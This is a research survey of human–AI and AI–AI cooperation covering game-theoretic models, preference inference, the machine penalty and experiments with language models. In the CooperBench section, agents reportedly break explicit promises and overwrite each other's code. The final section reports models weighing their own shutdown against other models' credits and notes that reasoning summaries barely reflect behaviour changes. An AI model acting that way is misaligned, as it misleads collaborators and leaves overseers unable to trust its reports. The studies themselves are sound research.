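A partner who alternates between A and B belongs to neither type. Such a partner defeats the agent just as it defeats fictitious play, and the agent averages 0.25 a round. The agent cannot tell from the formula that the partner fits neither type, because the probabilities assigned to the types in the library always add up to one.

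The best choice among the ten levers depends on which partners exist. As Treutlein and colleagues point out, an agent trained to play with partners from self-play would choose one of the 1-point levers, because those partners never pull the tenth. If a share $q$ of partners use other-play and the rest use self-play, the tenth lever earns $0.9q$ on average and each of the others earns $(1-q)/9$. The tenth lever is the better choice once $q$ exceeds about 11 per cent.

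Most work on ad hoc teamwork assumes that all the agents want the same thing. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, drop this assumption. In one of their environments, two agents collect fruit, some of which takes both of them to collect, but one may want apples and the other oranges. A goal is worth pursuing if the agent wants it and can either reach it alone or find a partner who wants it too. The agent first learns how to reach goals by imitating other agents, then learns which goals to pursue by trial and error. Also training it to predict its partner's actions helped more when it had less information about the partner's goals. Each agent in these environments displays a noisy signal of its goals. Without that signal, a partner would have to infer them from behaviour.

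### Goals and mistakes

Behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, because any action might be a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns $R$ into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

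Someone who cooperates in every round of a prisoner's dilemma may value cooperation and act on that value, may want to defect but always do the opposite of what she wants, or may cooperate out of habit and want nothing. Watching her longer can't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Suppose the shortest program that behaves like her is a million bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour let us compute it with little extra code, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million bits. The explanation that she wants nothing and just behaves this way is barely longer than that. A sensible explanation must also record which of her choices were mistakes, which probably takes many more bits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove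 it, and the comparison depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Simplicity also can't rule out the explanation that she wants the opposite of what she appears to want, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols.

Logit choice shows the same ambiguity in numbers. If a person cooperates 80 per cent of the time and $\Delta$ is how much more she values cooperating than defecting, then $\beta\Delta=\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Her behaviour determines only the product:

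| Assumed precision $\beta$ | Inferred $\Delta$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| −1.39 | −1 |

The last row gives her the payoffs of the original game and assumes that she tends to choose what is worse for her. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive rules it out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such requirements normative assumptions, since no observation of her behaviour can justify them. They discuss several:

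- **Noisy rationality.** People choose better actions more often. This settles the sign of $\Delta$, but it misreads systematic errors as preferences.
- **A list of biases.** The modeller specifies which errors are possible, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, and estimates them together with the person's goals. An error missing from the list still counts as a preference.
- **Tasks with known goals.** The modeller learns the planner where the goal is known and applies it elsewhere, assuming that people plan in the same way in both settings.
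- **Limited computation.** Apparent biases are good uses of limited thinking in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes human goals roughly match evolution's.
- **Shared human judgement.** People often agree about who is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that a designer could try to write down.

The auction studies relied on assumptions about how bidders reason. Nisan and Noti had set the bidders' values themselves, so they could call overbidding a mistake. Nekipelov and colleagues had to infer the values by finding those that minimised the bidders' regret.

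Consistency is a normative assumption too. It rules out a partner who always does the opposite of what it wants, since that partner would have high regret, but allows one who is indifferent to every outcome and so never has any regret.

An agent that only has to predict its partner in a familiar game doesn't need to know which of the three explanations of the cooperator is correct, because all three lead to the same predictions. The explanation matters when the agent has to serve its partner, because altruistic regret depends on the partner's payoffs, and the wrong explanation could lead the agent to work against the person it is supposed to help.

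### People and machines

The six assumptions differ in how well they carry over from people to AI agents:

| Assumption | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Limited depth | Plausible in unfamiliar games, where few people reason more than about four steps ahead | Depth varies with the model and the prompt |
| Noisy choice | Describes random slips but misses systematic errors | Needs a separate estimate for each model and prompt |
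| Simplest best response | Plausible, but nobody can measure the size of a person's strategy | A language model has the same size whatever strategy it plays |
| Closeness to recorded play | Good where there are many records of similar people | Possible with the agent's own records, until its developer changes it |
| Separate solutions to the same problem | Poor where labels matter, since people use them to coordinate | Good if the designers chose the same method |
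| Library of types | Covers the types that someone included | Covers the types that someone included |

A model of human behaviour might also describe language models, since they learn from human writing. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) give partial support for this in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, which tested language models in rock-paper-scissors and prisoner's dilemma experiments designed for people. The models showed human habits, such as changing strategy depending on the last result and cooperating more when future encounters were likely. But they applied these habits more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game. A model fitted to people would therefore predict that an AI partner adapts sooner than it does.

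Payoffs are also less informative about machines than about people. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that well-designed payments can align a human worker with a team's goals, but that an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on its training. Four of the six assumptions (limited depth, noisy choice, the simplest best response and the KL penalty) start from the partner's payoffs. A designer may not know whether the payoffs in the table influence an AI partner's behavior at all.

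A library of types suits both human and AI partners best, because its entries can come from any of the other models. Bakhtin and colleagues' spread of $\lambda$ values is a small library. A designer could add level-k players, agents trained with other-play and recordings of particular AI systems. If an AI partner is publicly available, the designer can also run it thousands of times before the first real meeting, which nobody can do with a human stranger. Those trials are useful only if they use the same instructions as the deployed agent, and the company that deploys it may keep those instructions secret.

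## Experiments with human and artificial partners

Loftin and colleagues want an artificial agent to cooperate with people nearly as well as people cooperate with one another. Testing this requires comparing how well the agent does with people to how well people do with each other. Results from pairs of agents show how much room there is for improvement. Few studies measure all three kinds of pair, and none tests the theorems directly. People in these experiments play between one and about fifty rounds, while most of the guarantees become useful only after thousands.

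### Twenty-five algorithms

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, began by matching 25 existing algorithms against one another. They used 144 types of game with two players and two actions each, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. They then ranked the algorithms on six measures, such as average payoff and worst result. The table gives average ranks for some of them:

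| Algorithm | Average rank out of 25 |
|---|---|
| S++ | 1.2 |
| Manipulator (Powers and Shoham) | 3.7 |
| Bully, which leads and doesn't give way | 4.8 |
| Fictitious play | 8.1 |
| EEE (de Farias and Megiddo) | 9.1 |
| WoLF-PHC (Bowling and Veloso) | 14.2 |
| Godfather, a generalised tit-for-tat | 15.3 |
| EXP3 | 17.2 |
| WMA, a form of multiplicative weights | 19.2 |
| Random moves | 24.4 |

Algorithms that minimise regret did badly. Multiplicative weights improved in longer games, but even over 50,000 rounds it ranked only between 12th and 17th. This supports Loftin and colleagues' decision to require more than consistency. Their agent, which adds a convention, wasn't tested because it didn't exist yet. A different field of opponents would also have produced different ranks.

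### How S# works

The winner, S++, chooses among 13 strategies that it computes from the game's payoffs before play starts. It first finds five outcomes the players could agree on, ranging from one that favours itself to one that favours its partner. For each outcome, it computes one strategy that plays S++'s part and another that also punishes a partner who deviates, until the deviation is no longer profitable. The remaining three strategies include the maximin strategy and a simple learner.

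S++ also keeps an aspiration level $\alpha$, the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that could earn at least this much if things go well. It follows one of them for $m$ rounds, earns an average of $R$, and adjusts its aspiration:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda^m\alpha+(1-\lambda^m)R .$$

Suppose two copies play the prisoner's dilemma with an aspiration of 3.5 and $\lambda^m=0.9$. Mutual cooperation gives each copy 3, so both try for something better and end up defecting, which gives each of them 1. Their aspirations fall to 3.25, then 3.03, then 2.82. Mutual cooperation is now good enough to consider, and once two copies reach it, they rarely leave. They need to know both players' payoffs, but they don't need a convention to specify the outcome in advance.

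S# is a version of S++ that can also exchange messages. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they are not binding and have no direct effect on payoffs. Each strategy comes with a set of phrases for announcing a plan, threatening punishment, praising the partner or forgiving it. When the partner proposes a plan, S# narrows its choice to strategies that fit the proposal, provided they meet its aspiration level. It gives less weight to messages from partners who break their word, and stops sending messages to those who repeatedly ignore its proposals.

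### People, machines and mixed pairs

Without messages, pairs of one person and S++ reached the cooperative outcome in less than 30 per cent of rounds over four games of at least 50 rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017), reports that people did no better with one another. S++ had therefore already succeeded by Loftin and colleagues' relative standard, although it would fail if judged by its absolute score.

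In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or S#. Some pairs could send messages from a fixed list before each round. Crandall and colleagues found that this doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. They detected no difference in how often participants judged S# and human partners to be human.

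Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. Even without exchanging messages, they cooperated as often as pairs of people who could. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference between human pairs and S# pairs to two human habits. Some people abandoned cooperation after establishing it, which usually left them worse off, and many broke promises. If people had done neither, with everything else unchanged, they estimate that human pairs would have cooperated almost as often as pairs of S#.

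The study comes closest to testing Loftin and colleagues' goal, and S# met that goal. Crandall and colleagues also set a higher standard of success than compatibility. They counted a round as cooperative only if the players reached the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over their security values, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation.

Most of the formal models miss the benefit of messages because their agents can signal only through their moves. Signaling with a ten-move handshake uses up ten rounds of play that a sentence would save. But S# knew the payoffs, and its partners didn't know they might be playing with a machine. Both conditions can fail outside a laboratory.

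### When people and machines prefer different solutions

Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020), in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, looked into why S# fails when it can't talk. In their game, two players take turns picking blocks until each has three, and matching sets earn money. The players can cooperate safely by each collecting a modest set every round. They can earn more by alternating who gets the valuable square blocks, but whoever gives up the squares first has to trust the other to return the favour. The table shows what usually happened over 15 rounds:

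| Pair | With communication | Without communication |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Taking turns | Safe split |
| Two copies of S# | Taking turns | Taking turns |
| A person and S# | Taking turns | Fighting, in which both lose money |

When the robot running S# sent no signals, people cooperated with it in only about a quarter of rounds. The rate was more than twice as high in the other conditions.

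Whiting and colleagues had a human assistant secretly play the moves that S# chose, to test whether people were reacting to the robot or to its strategy. The ten people who faced this assistant fought about as much as those who faced the robot, and earned about half as much as people in human pairs. The strategy therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the partner was a robot or a human, though with ten participants the drop in overall cooperation was only marginally significant.

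This result resembles the case of the two agents with opposite conventions. Each population had a good way of cooperating internally, but the two ways were incompatible. The model of socially intelligent agents allows for this failure. The result is also hard to reconcile with any model in which players care only about average payoffs, because people who had no way to talk gave up money to avoid risk.

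Even when the robot and its human partners cooperated, they didn't earn equal amounts. Across all the robot's conditions, the robot averaged 90 cents a round and its partners 61 cents. In 12 of the 22 interactions where it could voice its strategy, the robot proposed that it should always get the squares. People made the same proposal for themselves in only four.

### Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy

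Another line of work trains agents in video games and board games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained in self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with a model of human play. An agent trained with such a model did better. The pattern was similar but weaker with real people. This casts doubt on the assumption that a partner will have solved the problem in the same way as the agent.

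Two years later, Strouse and colleagues showed in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that an agent can learn to cooperate with people by training with varied artificial partners, without recordings of human play. They trained it with many self-play agents, including versions saved partway through training, which played badly in various ways. With human partners in Overcooked, it scored higher than agents trained in self-play and higher than one trained with a model of human play. People also preferred it.

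A team's score doesn't always reflect what people think of their partner. In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play Hanabi with an agent trained by other-play and with one that followed hand-written rules. Scores didn't differ significantly between the two agents, but people clearly preferred the rule-based one. Other-play stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels, but that isn't enough to make their hints easy for people to understand.

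The Diplomacy tournaments measured how well each agent did for itself, since each player tries to win. In 200 games without messages, Bakhtin and colleagues' agent came first among 62 human participants and several programs. Cicero, a 2022 agent from Meta that negotiated in ordinary language, played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results support staying close to recorded human play. They don't show whether the agents' allies did well, which altruistic regret would measure.

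By 2025, researchers were looking for cheaper ways to test how well agents cooperate with humans. Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, in which agents play Hanabi with stand-ins for human players, trained on a large set of human games. Developers can submit agents for testing but get only 3,079 human games to train them on. Using stand-ins makes the results repeatable, but people might play differently if they know their partner is a machine, and the stand-ins don't.

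In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha and colleagues varied the task instead of the partner, training an agent with a single partner across an enormous range of randomly generated kitchens. The agent worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods. An arbitrary habit that works in one kitchen fails in most others, so the agent had to learn more general habits, such as keeping out of its partner's way. The finding suggests that strangers can share some conventions more easily than is implied by the formal definition, which treats every convention as equally arbitrary.

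### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial, an effect researchers call the machine penalty. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that separated what a partner does from what people believe it is. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told them the truth or a lie about which it was, according to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026). People cooperated more with the bots than with other people, but this advantage disappeared when they knew their partner was a bot.

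Experience with the bots didn't change how people treated them. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, a senior author, told Scientific American. If people had merely expected bots to defect, many rounds of cooperation should have corrected that expectation.

Evidence from single-round games also suggests that expectations aren't the main cause. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports how many people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma:

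| Country | With a person | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 49% | 36% |
| Japan | 41% | 42% |

People in the United States and Japan expected similar behaviour from human and AI partners. Americans still cooperated less with the AI agent than with humans, apparently because many of them minded less about taking advantage of it. The American difference only just reached significance in a one-sided test, and the Japanese data show no sign of lower cooperation with AI.

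Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) found in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* that their 1,198 participants reciprocated much more when they knew a human would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew nobody would. Experiments differ widely in what they tell participants about who receives the payoff, which may explain part of the disagreement between their results.

People cooperate less with partners they believe are machines, but combining rewards and punishments can remove this difference. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common fund. Letting participants either reward or punish one another raised cooperation with supposed machines, but only allowing both closed the gap with supposed humans.

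### Conversations with a language model

An agent that can talk freely may also overcome the penalty, depending on how it behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner and a short chat each round. Partners were other students or GPT-4 agents instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair agents considered both sides' interests but gave slightly more weight to their own.

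When participants knew what their partner was, only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as humans did. Participants rated the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises, as more trustworthy than humans but cooperated with them less. They also broke promises to every kind of agent more often than promises to humans.

An agent that always cooperates can therefore be a poor choice, even if its aim is to get others to cooperate. The fair agents sometimes broke promises, and people cooperated most with agents that broke them occasionally. The broken promises may not have caused this, since the personas also differed in how they talked and reasoned. Nobody met the same partner twice, so the study doesn't show how people respond to an agent's reactions over time.

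Repeated games produced a different result. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reported an experiment in which 234 people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with either GPT-5.2 or another person. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted five rounds on average. People knew which kind of partner they had.

| Partner | Chat | People | Rounds in which both cooperated |
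|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 54 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 72 | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 54 | 69% |

A single conversation before the game had almost the full effect. With chat before every round, people showed no machine penalty and may even have cooperated more with GPT-5.2 than with other people. The 14-point gap in the table overstates this difference, because the table counts only rounds in which both players cooperated, and GPT-5.2 nearly always did. People's own cooperation rate was only about 8 points higher with GPT-5.2 than with another person, and this difference was no longer significant in the last three games.

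The groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while the group without chat and the human pairs played in Birmingham, so location could account for some of the difference between them. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, since both laboratories recruit similar students. The 36-point effect of chat is probably too large for location to explain, but an 8-point difference might be small enough.

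The payoffs help to explain why one conversation was enough. A player gets 30 for mutual cooperation, 17 for mutual defection, 37 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Suppose a player thinks that the partner either uses a grim trigger or always defects. The expected totals over a game are:

| Player's strategy | Against a grim trigger | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 150 | 68 |
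| Always defect | 105 | 85 |

Cooperation is the better choice if the probability that the partner plays grim trigger is above $17/62$, or about 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in nearly every game, even without chat, but only 50 to 65 per cent of people did. Conversation only had to convince the rest that GPT-5.2 was likely to cooperate. This fits the Bayesian models, in which cooperation between two agents depends on their priors, although the experiment didn't measure anyone's beliefs. People also learned without chat. Joint cooperation rose from 34 per cent in the first three games to 52 per cent in the last three.

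The results fit the assumption of low regret less well. A person who always cooperates with a cooperative partner has an external regret of 7 per round, or 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five-round games are far too short to test consistency, but a designer who expected such people to learn to defect soon would have been wrong throughout all seven games.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated which strategies people used. When players could chat before every round, about 40 per cent of people who faced another person seemed to play tit-for-tat, and nobody who faced GPT-5.2 did. About 40 per cent of those who faced GPT-5.2 seemed to cooperate unconditionally, compared with 15 per cent of those who faced a person. These estimates are uncertain, because tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical until a partner defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. The chat messages are also only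 a partial guide to people's strategies, because people carried out their threats to punish a defection only about half the time.

### When a partner responds to a label

In the formal models, partners respond only to the history of play. People who cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine are also responding to that knowledge, which is not part of the history. The models can accommodate this if the knowledge changes a person's beliefs or payoffs.

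The evidence on expectations and on who receives the winnings favours the view that people treat human and machine partners differently because they value the partners' earnings differently. If cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives her partner 3, she will cooperate whatever the partner does, as long as she values each of the partner's points at more than a third of one of her own. She might value a human's points at half her own and a machine's at nothing. Her type then depends on her partner, and an agent that learned it from her games with people would wrongly predict that she cooperates with machines.

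The penalty affects compatibility, because people may be compatible with one another and still not be compatible with an agent that makes exactly the moves a person would make. It doesn't affect low regret, since a person who always defects against machines in the dilemma has no regret.

The guarantee for imitate-then-commit assumes that a new partner will treat the agent as members of the population treat one another. If labeling the agent as artificial makes people play the opening differently with probability $d$, the bound on altruistic regret needs an extra term of up to $d$ per round. A designer who has to disclose that the agent is artificial should collect recordings of people playing with agents they know to be AI, because these could reduce the extra term, while more recordings of people playing with each other can't.

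A partner's behaviour affects cooperation whether the partner is labelled human or AI, and the label itself doesn't always matter. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, people had 2.5 times the odds of cooperating with a partner who played tit-for-tat as with one who moved at random, after accounting for whether they believed the partner was a bot. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation in mixed human-AI groups followed the group's behaviour, not its members' labels. Participants saw only anonymous totals, so they couldn't single out the machine. A model in which partners respond only to actions is more plausible in such a setting than in a one-on-one conversation.

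### Coding agents that share a task

Language-model agents also have trouble cooperating with each other, even when they share a goal. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks built from 12 open-source libraries. Each task requires two compatible features that usually affect the same code. In the paired condition, each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but the agents can message each other at any time. They succeed if their changes merge and pass the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features.

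The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two smaller Qwen3 models. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only about 25 per cent of tasks, around 50 per cent below the solo rate. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Messages led to fewer conflicting edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents ignored direct questions, sent information too late to be useful, broke explicit promises, and overwrote each other's work, believing it would merge.

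These agents shared a goal and ran on the same model, so by most of the theory's standards they should have cooperated easily. The result is some evidence against the idea that copies will coordinate because they reason alike. It doesn't test compatibility, since the agents couldn't see each other's actions and had only one attempt at each task.

Some of the gap could also appear without any failure to coordinate. Suppose an agent understands a library properly in half of its runs, and can then build any feature successfully. A solo agent would succeed half the time. Two agents would succeed a quarter of the time, even with perfect messages, because each would have to understand the library independently. The broken promises and overwritten code show that coordination did fail, but not how much of the gap those failures caused.

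Khatua and colleagues contrast their results with human teams, but they didn't have pairs of programmers attempt the tasks. The benchmark compares agents working together only with an agent working alone. The models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### Descriptions of identity and incentives

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model played an agent that earns credits by doing tasks and shuts down if it can't pay for its computing. It chose between packages that gave different credits or tasks to itself and to another model. The researchers varied how they described the other model and whether future partners would learn of the choice. The other model never made a decision, so the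 study measures willingness to help rather than cooperation between two agents.

GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for another model as highly as its own if the prompt called that model its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals, and less highly otherwise. It was usually willing to be shut down so that its continuation could gain 10,000 credits, but almost never so that a fork could. The other model was an exact copy in both cases, and the two descriptions differed only in the words "continuation" and "fork".

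An embedded agent of the kind Meulemans and colleagues describe bases its choice on how similar the two agents are, and changing one word doesn't affect that similarity. Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol acts as if it cares about models described as close to itself. With other models, it was more generous when its choices would be public, as it would be if it expected something in return. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly.

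Claude Fable 5.1 helped nearly everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own and was willing to be shut down so that they could continue. Publicity made little difference to its choices. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a model be shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games.

Another condition more closely matched the argument for cooperating with copies. The prompt described the task as an evaluation that would run many times, with success measured by a model's average credits, which copies can raise by helping each other. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became less generous in general and mostly pursued their own immediate credits. Only Fable began to favour its copies over other models, as the argument suggests.

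These results are hard to explain with any model that starts from a table of payoffs, because the same credits led to different choices depending on a word, the audience, and which company had trained the model. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' dispositions change easily with the framing of a task, so the findings may not carry over to other settings. Reading a model's explanations isn't a reliable alternative to experiments, because several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning.
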